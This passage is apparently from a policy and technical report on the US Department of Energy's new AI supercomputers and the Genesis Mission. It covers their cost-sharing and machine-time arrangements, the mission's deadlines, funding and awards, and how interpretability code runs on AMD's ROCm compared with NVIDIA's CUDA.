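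Buying existing products avoids most of that wait, but it doesn't guarantee speed. Equinox also uses commercially available GPUs and a public-private partnership, but Lux was running first, helped by its small size. AMD rates the MI355X at 1.4 kilowatts, so all of Lux's GPUs together need less than 6 megawatts, and the site already supplies Frontier with several times that much. A cluster ten times the size would have required a much larger construction project.

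Discovery is too far in the future for interpretability researchers to include in their plans. By the middle of 2029, an open-weight model released today will be about as old as Llama-3.1 is now. In the meantime, Lux is the better system on which to request time, although half of its time is for the Genesis Mission and the other half is for AMD and paying partners.

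## How the partnerships divide cost and machine time

The Department of Energy normally pays a company to build a supercomputer and then allocates all of the machine's computing time. For Lux, Equinox and Solstice, it has offered companies a share of that time in return for investment. Only Lux's terms are public in any detail.

### The older model

When a laboratory needs a new flagship machine, it normally publishes its requirements, computer makers bid, and the department pays the winner with money from Congress. Frontier's contract, signed in 2019, was worth more than $600 million. The laboratory's computing centre then grants time on the machine to research projects. These grants, called allocations, are free if the researchers publish their results. A company that wants to keep its results private pays the full cost of its time.

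The money comes mainly from the Office of Science's computing programme. The Department of Energy requested $1,104.4 million for the programme in fiscal year 2027. That must cover all three centres as well as research in mathematics and computer science, so a $600 million machine is a large commitment. The centres also publish reports on how they use their machines. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *2024 OLCF Operational Assessment Report*, for instance, covers its allocation programmes and their difficulties.

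Companies also helped pay for the older machines. From 2017, the department's PathForward programme paid six companies $258 million to develop technology for exascale computers, and they had to cover at least 40% of the total cost. They could sell the resulting products elsewhere, but had no claim to time on the finished machines.

### What changed in 2025

The U.S. Department of Energy used Lux to introduce a model in which the department and private partners both invest in a machine and both use it. Officials hoped for "many" similar partnerships, according to a Reuters report relayed by SiliconANGLE (2025).

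How the two sides split the cost is much less clear. AMD (2025) gives no breakdown of the $1 billion for Lux and Discovery. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Department of Energy and AMD cut a $1 billion deal*, also relaying Reuters, reports that Oak Ridge hosts both machines while the companies pay for the hardware and software. That doesn't fit Discovery, which is an ordinary government purchase. It may be roughly right for Lux, though OLCF describes AMD as "co-investing with DOE", which could mean that the department paid for some of the hardware, or only that it supplied the building, power and staff.

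Most of the $1 billion is probably for Discovery. The price of a Lux node is not public, but if each cost about $300,000, including $200,000 for its eight GPUs, the 508 nodes cost about $150 million. Even if AMD paid for all of them, private money would make up only about 15% of the total, unless companies are also contributing to Discovery.

### Who gets Lux's time

OLCF puts Lux's capacity at 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node-hour is one hour's use of an eight-GPU node. That equals 400 nodes running continuously. Lux has about 508 nodes, so OLCF has presumably allowed for maintenance, idle time and nodes that run permanent services.

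Half of this time goes to the Genesis Mission. OLCF reserves the other half for paid use, including AMD's own development and testing. AMD will also offer part of the paid half to new partners, which can be public bodies or private companies.

The published split sets aside no time for the ordinary competitions through which scientists get access to Frontier. The free half goes to one federal programme with its own priorities, and everyone else has to pay for time.

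Paying partners must buy at least 175,000 node-hours for each six-month period:

| | Node-hours | GPU-hours | Equivalent in nodes running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Lux, one year | 3.5 million | 28 million | 400 |
| Genesis Mission half, one year | 1.75 million | 14 million | 200 |
| Paid half, one year | 1.75 million | 14 million | 200 |
| Minimum purchase, six months | 175,000 | 1.4 million | 40 |

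A partner must buy at least 5% of a year's total machine time and use it within six months, which takes up a fifth of the paid half during that period. The paid half can therefore serve at most five partners at once, and fewer after AMD takes its share.

Partners can use their hours unevenly. OLCF gives the example of using 400 nodes, or 3,200 GPUs, for 18 days spread over six months. Projects can start in any month and last from six months to five years. The freedom to use 3,200 GPUs one week and none the next is unusual, but OLCF seems to overstate this when it says that no other system offers GPUs on this scale without a long-term, reserved commitment. Cloud companies also rent out large clusters for short periods.

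OLCF charges partners the "DOE User Facility rate" but gives no price, so the cost of the minimum purchase can only be estimated. In late 2025, cloud companies' list prices for the MI355X ranged from about $2.60 per GPU-hour on long contracts to $8.60 at Oracle's standard rate. At those prices, the minimum of 1.4 million GPU-hours would cost between $3.6 million and $12 million. The lower end is more realistic because a buyer of this size would normally get a discount, though prices may have changed since.

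The official rate could be even lower if it only has to cover costs. Spreading the assumed $300,000 per node over five years of use gives about $9 per node-hour. The minimum purchase would then cost about $1.5 million, plus power and staff.

It is also unclear how AMD pays for its share. Lockwood understands that AMD will buy time from Oak Ridge "on some sort of cost recovery basis", which is compatible with OLCF's talk of co-investment. If AMD paid for hardware up front, it loses money when nobody wants the paid half, whereas the laboratory bears that risk if AMD pays by the hour and hasn't promised to buy a fixed amount.

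Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE’s newest AI supercomputers* (2025) called Lux "AMD-led", but OLCF now says it operates the machine for the Department of Energy. Lux therefore looks more like a government-run machine with one very large customer than a company's machine on government land, though the contract could show otherwise.

### Equinox and Solstice

The Department of Energy has promised "shared investments and shared computing power" between government and industry for the Argonne machines. It has not announced how much anyone will invest, who will own the hardware or how the partners will divide the machine time. NVIDIA and Oracle could be investors, suppliers offering a discount, or ordinary sellers.

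Lockwood writes that it is unclear who is paying for Solstice, where it will go or exactly what research it is for. Argonne says Solstice will be on its campus, which partly answers the question of location, but it is still unclear who is paying and exactly what research the machine is for.

Lockwood thinks Equinox will be an Oracle "dedicated region" in Argonne's data centre, which is a section of Oracle's cloud that the company installs and runs in a customer's building. Oracle would then normally own the equipment, and the department would be Oracle's landlord and customer. But Lockwood is comparing Equinox with Lux, and Oracle is no longer part of that project, so the comparison is weak evidence about Equinox.

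The lack of information matters more because Solstice will probably be expensive. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs costs very roughly $3 million, so Solstice's 100,000 GPUs would cost about $4 billion and Equinox's 10,000 about $400 million. Solstice alone would cost nearly four times the annual budget of the Office of Science's computing programme. Either companies will pay for most of it, and presumably expect much of the machine time in return, or the department will need far more money from Congress. Electricity would add about $90 million a year, assuming a draw of 170 megawatts at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour.

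The clearest figure for public spending on these machines is the $1.2 billion that the Department of Energy requested in April 2026 for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which had received nothing in the two previous years (*FY 2027 Congressional Justification*). According to Zhang's *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research* (2026), the money would pay for operating Lux, Equinox and Solstice, upgrading the laboratories' infrastructure, and work on quantum computing. Hill Heat's *Budget Request for the Department of Energy for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) instead mentions seven AI supercomputers at Argonne and Oak Ridge, which matches Lux, Discovery and Argonne's five planned systems.

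By either count, the department was asking for more than the budget of its existing computing programme, and going by Zhang's description, most of that money would not buy GPUs. Hosting is a substantial public contribution, even if companies pay for all the hardware.

Congress may not provide the money. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* notes that the House spending bill gave the new office no money. The department had planned to use unspent money from the 2021 infrastructure law, and the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* reports that the House committee excluded such transfers from its figures. In early December 2026, Congress had still not made final decisions on 2027 spending, which were due by 11 December. Without this money, the department would have to cut other programmes, delay the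 machines or ask the companies for more.

### The case for the partnerships

The main argument for these partnerships, made by Energy Secretary Chris Wright among others, is that they deliver machines faster. Lux did arrive much faster than Frontier, but an ordinary purchase of existing GPUs might have been almost as fast, and Equinox is late despite its own partnership. The evidence so far supports buying existing products more than it supports sharing machine time with the seller.

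Private capital is a better argument for the partnerships. Half of Lux is more than twice as fast as all of Perlmutter in 16-bit arithmetic. If the department could not have afforded Lux on its own, free access to half of it is a clear gain for Genesis Mission scientists, whatever AMD does with the rest.

Companies can also contribute without taking a share of a government machine. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that Microsoft has committed $60 million to the mission, and calls the commitment "a mere drop in the bucket". Of the $60 million, $40 million is for cloud and AI credits for researchers over three years, and the rest is for engineering and support. At $3 per GPU-hour, the credits would buy about 13 million GPU-hours, slightly less than the Genesis Mission gets from Lux in one year.

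Another claimed benefit is early access to new hardware. The analyst Peddie argues in *Super-duper computer* that the government gets frontier computing sooner and the companies get a proving ground for their designs. Lux plausibly gives AMD a proving ground, since AMD can test its software on 4,000 GPUs alongside demanding users, who should benefit from the fixes. But it isn't plausible that Lux gave the government new hardware sooner. Its MI355X GPUs had been out for about 17 months when it entered the TOP500, whereas Frontier, an ordinary procurement, was already receiving its MI250X GPUs when AMD launched them. Doudna is also due to get Rubin GPUs within months of their launch.

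### The case against

Scientists get less time under this model than they would on a machine the government had bought outright. Whether this is a bad deal depends on the cost split. If AMD covers half of Lux's full cost, including power and staff, the public gets what it pays for. If AMD covers less, taxpayers are subsidising the company's testing and its partners' projects. Nobody outside the deal can check this because the figures haven't been disclosed, which is the most serious problem with the model so far.

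Some critics worry that the new programmes displace the department's other research. At a House hearing in June 2026, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, said that the Genesis Mission imposed a "Genesis tax" on that research (Zhang, 2026, *Energy Secretary Takes Heat in First House Science Hearing*). Wright replied that the mission takes nothing away because its AI tools apply to every scientific field, but the tools' broad usefulness doesn't show whether other research lost funding.

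Foster's criticism may not apply to the $1.2 billion, however. The House Science Committee says the money was reallocated from the Office of Science, but Zhang traces it to unspent funds for hydrogen projects. The Congressional Research Service's account of transfers from the infrastructure law supports Zhang. If Zhang is right, money meant for clean energy is paying for the new machines, and the department's proposed cuts to the Office of Science are separate.

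Foster also complained that the department seemed to announce projects "without the independent set of eyes". Foster was talking about fusion research and the department's decision to merge six scientific advisory committees into one, and did not directly criticize the supercomputer deals. Wright answered that the department hears from scientists in its laboratories, universities and industry. But informal advice does not replace published requirements and competing bids. The department said that it chose Discovery through a competitive process, but did not say the same of Lux. There may still have been some competition, but the public cannot judge whether another company would have offered more money or asked for less machine time.

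House Democrats had raised a related concern in December 2025, when they asked Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, whether the Genesis Mission would maintain a diverse range of partnerships, according to MeriTalk. By July 2026, its consortium had more than 340 members, including 157 companies, by Burt's count. That is diverse, but joining a consortium is very different from winning half of a supercomputer's time. AMD and NVIDIA each have a deal, so the department at least does not depend on a single chip maker.

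The department could still come to depend on its partners in other ways. Peddie lists funding cycles, memory supplies and the difficulty of moving software away from NVIDIA's CUDA as risks for the Oak Ridge machines. Sharing the machines also requires keeping different users' data strictly separate. Peddie expected Lux to rely on Oracle's cloud, but Oracle no longer appeared in public descriptions by the time the machine came online. So a project can survive the loss of one partner, though AMD would be much harder to replace.

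### How public each machine is

"Public compute" usually means computers that a government funds and opens to researchers under published rules. The new machines meet this description to very different degrees:

| Machine | Who pays | Who gets the time | Is it public compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doudna | The department | NERSC's users | Yes |
| Discovery | The department, as far as is known | Oak Ridge's users, as on Frontier | Yes, once it exists |
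| Lux | AMD and the department, split undisclosed | Half Genesis Mission, half AMD and paying partners | About half, and only for one programme |
| Equinox | Undisclosed mix of public and private money | Department researchers and possibly industry, split undisclosed | Partly, to an unknown extent |
| Solstice | Undisclosed; probably mostly private money | Government and industry, split undisclosed | Unknown, and probably less than Lux |

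The table leaves out Argonne's three smaller systems because their terms are even less clear. Control Design's *Department of Energy plans largest AI supercomputer* doesn't list Oracle as a partner for them, so any terms Oracle has agreed to for Equinox and Solstice may not apply.

Even a small public share of Solstice could matter a great deal because the machine is so large. A tenth of it would be 10,000 GPUs, which is as many as Equinox has in total and about five times the Genesis Mission's half of Lux.

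## What the Genesis Mission order requires and what has been built

Half of Lux's time goes to the Genesis Mission, and Argonne presents Equinox and Solstice as part of the mission too, so the mission's priorities will shape much of what the new machines do. Those priorities come from Executive Order 14363, which President Trump signed on 24 November 2025, and from the Department of Energy's later funding decisions.

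### What the order says

The White House's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Federal agencies hold what the order calls the world's largest collection of scientific datasets. The department is to train AI models on this data and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The mission is meant to use AI to study subjects other than AI itself, such as fusion or new materials.

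Energy Secretary Chris Wright is responsible for carrying out the mission within the department, while the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, runs the mission as its director. The order also calls for fellowships with access to the mission's computers, standard agreements with outside partners, and strict vetting of users.

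The order does not set a target of doubling the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, though officials often say the mission will do this. Such a target would be hard to check because scientists have no agreed measure of productivity.

The executive order applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the department can carry it out only with money that Congress provides. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a researcher who is refused machine time can't use it to demand access. A later president could revoke it. According to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), Gil wants Congress to spend more on research and to pass a bipartisan law that would make the mission permanent.

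### The Platform

The order's largest task is to build the American Science and Security Platform, which has six components:

1. Computing, meaning the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud systems, for training AI models, running them and doing simulations.
2. AI frameworks, including agents that explore possible designs and evaluate the results of experiments.
3. Computational tools, such as predictive models, simulations and software for improving designs.
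4. Foundation models for particular sciences. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that researchers can adapt to many tasks.
5. Secure access to datasets, including companies' private data and synthetic data from the department's own computers.
6. Tools for experiments and manufacturing that AI can help to run, such as robotic laboratories.

The new supercomputers are only part of the first component, which also includes older machines such as Frontier and Aurora.

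The department announced its first $320 million for the mission in December 2025. insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025) calls the American Science Cloud, which will host AI models and data for researchers, the cornerstone of the Platform's infrastructure. Most of the money went to national laboratories, including $30 million to Argonne (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, 2025).

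It is hard to tell how much of the Platform works. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* says it already "integrates" supercomputers, experimental facilities and data into one "SI-driven discovery system". (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI since September 2026.) But an overview page that the department updated in September 2026 says the mission "is building" the Platform. Shortly before the first research awards in July, *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, still called the American Science Cloud "to-be-built".

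Many parts of the Platform already exist, since Lux is running and the laboratories have had supercomputers, instruments and datasets for decades. Connecting them is harder. On a finished Platform, a scientist might find a dataset from one laboratory, train a model on it at a second and use the model to steer an experiment at a third, without applying to each laboratory separately. The department has not shown publicly that outside researchers can do this.

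### The deadlines

The order sets a series of deadlines, counted from 24 November 2025:

| Deadline | Date | What the order requires | What was public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 23 January 2026 | Send the science adviser a list of at least 20 challenges | List of 26, published on 12 February |
| 30 days after the list | 22 February, if the list was on time | Work with other agencies on an expanded list | List from more than 15 agencies, announced in July |
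| 90 days | 22 February | Identify available computers, storage and networks | No known inventory |
| 120 days | 24 March | Choose the first datasets and models, and plan how to add more data | No known list or plan |
| 240 days | 22 July | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities | No known review |
| 270 days | 21 August | Try to demonstrate the Platform on at least one challenge | Demonstration unconfirmed |
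| One year | 24 November | Report to the president | Anniversary web page; delivery of the report unconfirmed |

The order doesn't require the department to publish any of these documents, so the gaps in the last column don't prove that it missed its deadlines. The list of 26 challenges may have reached Kratsios on time, although the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) came out 20 days after the deadline. The expanded list looks later, at about five months.

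The computing inventory would be especially useful to outside researchers, since it should cover the laboratories' machines, cloud systems and whatever industry partners can offer. Gil gave a rough idea of the result in February 2026, two weeks before it was due. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he told staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory that the laboratories did not have enough computing for the mission. He described a "massive" gap between the computing available and what the laboratories and universities could use.

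The 270-day deadline was the main technical test, but it only required the department to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability for one challenge, if it had the money. FedScoop reported early in 2026 that the department planned to unveil a "minimum viable product" (the simplest version that works) later in the year and had not decided what form the demonstration would take. Brookhaven was also using data from its particle accelerators to build a prototype of the Platform, which its interim director, John Hill, expected to be ready within a few months. That prototype might have met the requirement, but the department does not appear to have announced that it did.

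The Department of Energy's first-anniversary page, "One Year of the Genesis Mission", says that the first year was about building capabilities, partnerships and a national community. The order requires a more specific annual report, which must describe the Platform's operational status, how far the laboratories share computing, how many people use the Platform (including students), and what research and partnerships have produced. If the president has received such a report, publishing it would clear up much of the uncertainty about the Platform.

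### From challenges to projects

The challenges determine which research the mission supports. The 26 published in February include delivering fusion energy sooner, predicting the supply of water for energy, and keeping nuclear materials out of the wrong hands. IFP found that they largely came from existing projects at the national laboratories. Some have measurable goals, such as building nuclear reactors twice as fast and cutting their operating costs by more than half. Others depend on machines that don't exist yet, such as the nuclear cleanup challenge, which was to use Equinox.

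Other agencies then added their own priorities. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes 18 challenges, including the causes of chronic disease, childhood cancer and veterans' health. In one, NASA and the Department of Energy will use AI to search more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft.

On 17 March 2026, the department invited research teams to apply for $293 million in funding for projects to address the challenges, according to Nuclear News' *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications* (2026). Six of its offices took part, including the Office of Science and the office for nuclear cleanup. Phase I was for smaller projects, while Phase II was for large teams that had to include national laboratories, companies, and universities or other non-profits. The department gave Phase I winners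 until 17 December 2026 to apply for Phase II.

More than 5,000 proposals arrived. Gil told Axios that this was a department record, about two and a half times the previous one. On 22 July, the department selected 278 projects, fewer than 6% of the proposals. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) breaks them down by the type of institution in charge:

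| Lead institution | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 168 | 60% |
| National laboratories | 87 | 31% |
| Companies | 19 | 7% |
| Non-profits | 4 | 1% |

Universities did well, which is encouraging for academic interpretability researchers. Non-profits led only four projects, though it is unclear how many applied. Companies made up 157 of the 342 participating institutions but led 19 projects, so most were partners.

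The largest award was $60 million over three years for nuclear energy. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) calculated in its science policy newsletter that this was about a fifth of the money for all 278 projects (AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026)). The other 277 would get under $1 million each on average, enough to pay a few researchers for a year or two. Selection did not guarantee funding, since the department still had to negotiate each award and could withdraw it.

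The second round had fewer but larger awards. On 8 October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) announced 12 Phase II projects worth $159 million, or about $13 million each, and six more Phase I projects. One of the large teams, led by Commonwealth Fusion Systems, will build a simulated copy of its SPARC fusion device. Another, led by MIT, will use AI to speed up calculations in particle physics. The department gives a total of 297 projects for the first year, but 278 from the first round and 18 from the second make 296, and it does not explain the difference.

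IFP supports the mission but thinks its 26 goals are too many, and points out that the Manhattan Project had one. It also argues that building a platform for all of science is a different job from solving specific energy problems, and wants the department to decide which comes first. The case for fewer goals seems right for the large projects, which need years of money and attention. It is less convincing for the small ones, since nobody knows which fields AI will help most and 277 cheap attempts are a reasonable way to find out. IFP acknowledges that the long list also has a political use. Shortening it would hurt some laboratories more than others, and members of Congress might oppose a programme that did nothing for their own districts.

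### What the $5 billion consists of

In July 2026, the White House announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments to the mission but did not say how much each agency would provide. Some agencies gave their own figures. The table's amounts for the departments of Energy and Defense and for NASA come from AIP. The other two come from NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* and the Department of the Interior's *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission*.

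| Agency | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense | Over $1.5 billion | $200 million in fiscal 2026, $1.3 billion in 2027 |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Over $1.2 billion | Fiscal 2026 and 2027 |
| Department of Energy | Over $250 million | Research awards announced in July 2026 |
| Department of the Interior | About $110 million | Fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
| NASA | Over $100 million | "The next few years" |

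These add up to about $3.2 billion. If the White House counted all of them, almost $2 billion is unaccounted for. Part of that probably comes from the National Science Foundation, which Kratsios named as a source when he spoke to a House committee (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

Much of the $5 billion is not new money. NIH counts funding it had already committed or planned for work that fits the challenges. The Interior Department's figure includes fiscal year 2025, which ended eight weeks before Trump signed the order. The largest item, $1.3 billion from the Department of Defense, is in the fiscal year 2027 budget, which is not yet settled. Kratsios also told the committee that total federal research funding would fall in 2027. The announcement is therefore better evidence of what agencies will label as Genesis work than of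 how much more research they will pay for.

Little of the money seems to be for supercomputers. The Department of Energy's $250 million is for research projects, and its $1.2 billion request for running the new machines and related work is a separate budget item. In May 2026, a House committee offered much less. AIP's *The Week of May 25, 2026* (2026) reports that the committee's bill had $60 million for Equinox and Lux, inside the existing computing programme's budget, and nothing for Solstice. The committee refused to fund any future AI supercomputers until it better understood their infrastructure, operations and later costs. That condition is reasonable, given how little the department has disclosed about Solstice.

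### What the companies contribute

Apart from the deals for the machines themselves, some companies take part in the mission by working on funded projects. In December 2025, 24 organisations, including the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the chip maker NVIDIA, also signed memorandums of understanding with the department. Such a memorandum normally records an intention to work together and doesn't oblige either side to spend money.

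The third way is the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the department created in February 2026. According to IFP, members are expected to contribute resources such as computing power, use of AI models or expertise, and in return get access to the department's data, expertise and infrastructure. The Department of Energy (2026) lists 63 members: its 17 laboratories, five nuclear weapons sites, and 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropic organisations. Universities could join from July. Burt counts more than 340 members, but probably confused the consortium with the July projects, which include 342 institutions.

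Members had promised more than $800 million by then, in addition to the $5 billion in federal money. The pledges include computing, access to AI models, cloud services, expertise and some direct funding, but the department does not say how much of each. Google pledged $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, which pay for the use of AI models. Together with Microsoft's $60 million, that accounts for only about an eighth of the total. Companies tend to value such gifts at list prices, although giving away spare capacity costs them much less.

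An interpretability researcher could use cloud credits to rent GPUs and run an open-weight model, but would get little from even a large number of tokens for a closed model. The memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic could in principle lead to deeper access to those companies' models, but nothing the department has announced suggests that they will.

### Does Genesis take money from other research?

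Critics of the mission complain that the administration is cutting the science that Genesis is supposed to speed up, and that Genesis itself takes money from that science. Representative Bill Foster called the second problem a "Genesis tax".

The evidence for the first complaint is strong, at least regarding the administration's intentions. For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked Congress to cut the Office of Science by 15%, with cuts of 54% to biological and environmental research and 17% to research funding in both nuclear and high-energy physics. The computing programme would lose only 1%. House appropriators rejected most of this and proposed a 1% increase for the office. Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, also reports that agencies leading the AI effort face significant cuts.

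It is harder to show that Genesis caused the losses. In written testimony to Congress in December 2025, Gil said the mission would draw on a 2025 budget law and the Department of Energy's existing AI programmes. According to IFP, the law provided $150 million for civilian AI research and $115 million for the department's nuclear weapons agency. But the first platform awards and the March call came to $613 million, more than twice those two amounts combined, so most of the money had to come from regular budgets, as IFP also says.

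That doesn't settle whether other scientists lost funding. Nobody loses any if a laboratory was already spending $5 million on AI for fusion and now calls it a Genesis project, but ecologists do if an office cancels a $5 million ecology grant to pay for the same project. The clearest example of such a cut is in the 2027 request, which AIP reports would reduce funding for modelling Earth and environmental systems by 76% and redirect the rest towards "harnessing AI" and the Genesis Mission. This was only a proposal, and the House wanted to keep funding atmospheric research.

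Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research* estimates that one in three nuclear physicists whose grants expire in fiscal 2026 will not get them renewed, after an 18% reduction in grant money and the transfer of another 10% to Genesis. Granted AI is a commercial website, and its estimate needs some further assumption, since the two reductions add up to at most 28%. Even if its figures are right, the transfer to Genesis accounts for only about a third of the total reduction, and the rest could have been cut without the mission.

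In an interview that Zhang (2026) published as *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* on 20 November, Gil pushed back on reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. His testimony a year earlier suggests one possible defence, that the mission builds on the department's years of investment in AI. This is plausible for part of the money. But the department could make a much better case by publishing how many ordinary grants it renewed in each research programme before and after the mission began. Without those figures, it seems likely that Genesis has displaced some other research, but the wider cuts are probably the bigger problem.

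### Research on AI models themselves

The mission does not clearly include research on how AI models work or how to test them. The order calls for AI agents that evaluate experiments, but has no requirement to evaluate the agents themselves. Its security rules are about protecting data and computers and vetting the people who use them.

The challenges have the same gap. None of the 18 that the White House describes is about understanding, testing or assuring AI models, though the announcement says only that the challenges "include" these 18, so the list may not be complete. The earlier 26 also seem to lack such a challenge. IFP sorts their aims into scientific breakthroughs, lower costs, national security, manufacturing, better data centres and the digitisation of old nuclear records. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* also treats AI only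 as a tool, presenting the expanded list as problems on which AI can change the speed and nature of scientists' questions.

The call for proposals followed the challenges and asked for teams that would use new AI models to speed up research on them. A plan to study a language model for its own sake would have had no obvious heading. The large projects announced in October include work on RNA, enzymes, geothermal energy, microchips and particle accelerators, and their short descriptions all present AI as a tool for this kind of work. The July announcement mentions only a few fields, such as nuclear energy and chip design. Some of the 278 projects probably do test or try to explain the models they build, because a physicist needs to know whether a prediction is reliable, but this would usually be a step towards a result in physics and be budgeted as one.

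The mission does create a need for such research. One of its challenges is to use AI agents to shorten the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. The White House says these agents will work with "validated" simulations, but an agent can still draw a wrong conclusion from a validated simulation if it chooses the wrong inputs or misreads the output, so someone will have to check the agents too. The department also promises that the Platform will produce "trustworthy scientific output", and interpretability is one possible way to check whether a model's output can be trusted.

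For now, interpretability researchers probably have the best chance of fitting the mission's priorities if they study a scientific model. A team could use activation patching to find out which parts of a protein sequence a biology model relies on when it predicts an enzyme's function. That would suit the challenge on predicting living systems, and it might teach biologists something, but the findings may not carry over to large language models.

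The mission may also produce new models to study. In August 2026, the department launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative and invited applications. If the initiative leads to models with public weights, researchers outside the mission could examine the smaller ones on their own GPUs, without time on the department's machines.

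## Whether NVIDIA GPUs remove the software obstacle

The NVIDIA machines planned for Argonne and NERSC would spare interpretability researchers most of the work of porting, which means adapting code written for one kind of chip, such as NVIDIA's GPUs, to run on another. But ordinary interpretability experiments need little porting anyway, and there is little sign that interpretability researchers have used the large NVIDIA machines the department has had for years.

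### The software under an experiment

In the Llama experiment described earlier, the researcher sets three activations to 10 with about a dozen lines of Python. Those lines depend on several layers of other people's software:

| Layer | What it does | On NVIDIA GPUs | On AMD GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research library | Reads and changes activations | nnsight, TransformerLens, SAELens | The same |
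| Model program | Runs the model layer by layer | Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM | The same, with some gaps |
| PyTorch | Provides the mathematical operations | CUDA version | ROCm version |
| Kernels | Do each operation on the GPU | cuBLAS, FlashAttention and others | rocBLAS, AOTriton and others |
| Communication library | Moves data between GPUs | NCCL | RCCL |
| GPU platform | Compiles and starts the kernels | CUDA | ROCm |

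The research library is the most portable part of the software. The library in the Llama example, nnsight, works with any PyTorch model. It pauses the model at the chosen layer, runs the researcher's code on the activations and then resumes the model. Its November 2026 release has separate builds for different operating systems and Python versions, but not for different GPUs, since PyTorch handles the GPU. SAELens, a library for training sparse autoencoders, also relies on PyTorch to handle the GPU.

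TransformerLens, another popular library, used to contain its own rewritten version of every model it supported. Larson (2026) writes in *TransformerLens 3.0* that adding new models was the biggest problem with earlier versions. Each model took a lot of work, any difference from the original could introduce bugs, and support lagged behind the field. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, wraps the original Hugging Face code instead and supports 48 model architectures, up from about two dozen model families in version 2.0.

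The old delay affected researchers with NVIDIA GPUs as much as anyone else, and so does a gap in the new version. Its recommended way of loading a model has no option for spreading the model over several GPUs, and TransformerLens's migration guide describes the replacement as still being worked out.

Researchers have two main ways of running a model. Hugging Face's Transformers library contains fairly plain PyTorch code for each model, which is easy to inspect and change. vLLM is much faster because it processes many texts together and uses specialised kernels. Plug-ins such as *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) can save or change the activations at chosen layers while vLLM generates text. However, vLLM is less portable than Transformers because more of its speed comes from code written for particular chips.

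### How ROCm runs PyTorch code

CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming GPUs. It includes a version of C++, a compiler and a large set of libraries, and it runs natively only on NVIDIA's chips. ROCm is AMD's open-source counterpart. Its version of C++, called HIP, is so close to CUDA that many functions differ only in name. The function that reserves GPU memory, for example, is `cudaMalloc` in CUDA and `hipMalloc` in HIP. AMD's HIPIFY tool replaces such CUDA names with their HIP equivalents automatically.

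PyTorch's developers convert its CUDA code in this way when they build the AMD version, so researchers don't have to. They also kept the CUDA names, so `device="cuda"` in a PyTorch program selects the AMD GPU on an AMD machine. PyTorch's *HIP (ROCm) semantics* (2021, last updated August 2026) explains that they did this so that existing code would need few changes or none. TransformerLens's own examples contain `device="cuda"`, which works on both AMD and NVIDIA GPUs despite its name.

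Suppose the Llama experiment runs on Lux. The model program reaches layer 16 and calls PyTorch to multiply two tables of numbers. PyTorch passes the multiplication to AMD's matrix library instead of NVIDIA's cuBLAS, which it would use on an NVIDIA machine. The library picks a kernel suited to the MI355X, and the result comes back as an ordinary PyTorch object. nnsight can then read it or write a 10 into it, as before. The researcher would need to install the ROCm version of PyTorch but probably wouldn't need to change any of the dozen lines of code.

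The numbers may not match to the last digit, because different kernels add up the same products in different orders, which gives slightly different rounding errors. An effect as large as turning "truth" into "lie" should survive these differences. Someone looking for very small effects should run both the normal and the changed version on the same machine.

### Where code still breaks or slows down

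A GPU kernel is a small program that thousands of threads run at once. Most interpretability researchers never write their own, but some have to when PyTorch's standard operations use too much memory.

In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, for example, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) train "lenses", small add-ons that turn the activations at one point in a model into a guess at its next word. Training compares each guess with the model's final prediction. To save memory, it compares only some of the words in the vocabulary, and the selection differs at every position in the text.

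With standard operations, the GPU first has to copy a row of 4,096 numbers for each selected word. For 512 words at each of 8,192 positions, the copies take 68.7 GB. The team therefore wrote a CUDA kernel in which each thread computes one word's score directly and keeps only a running total. This reduced peak memory to 0.15 GB.

That kernel will not run on Lux without changes, but it should be easy to port. Each thread multiplies pairs of numbers and adds the products, which needs no special NVIDIA instructions. On an AMD machine, PyTorch can apply HIPIFY automatically when it compiles such an add-on.

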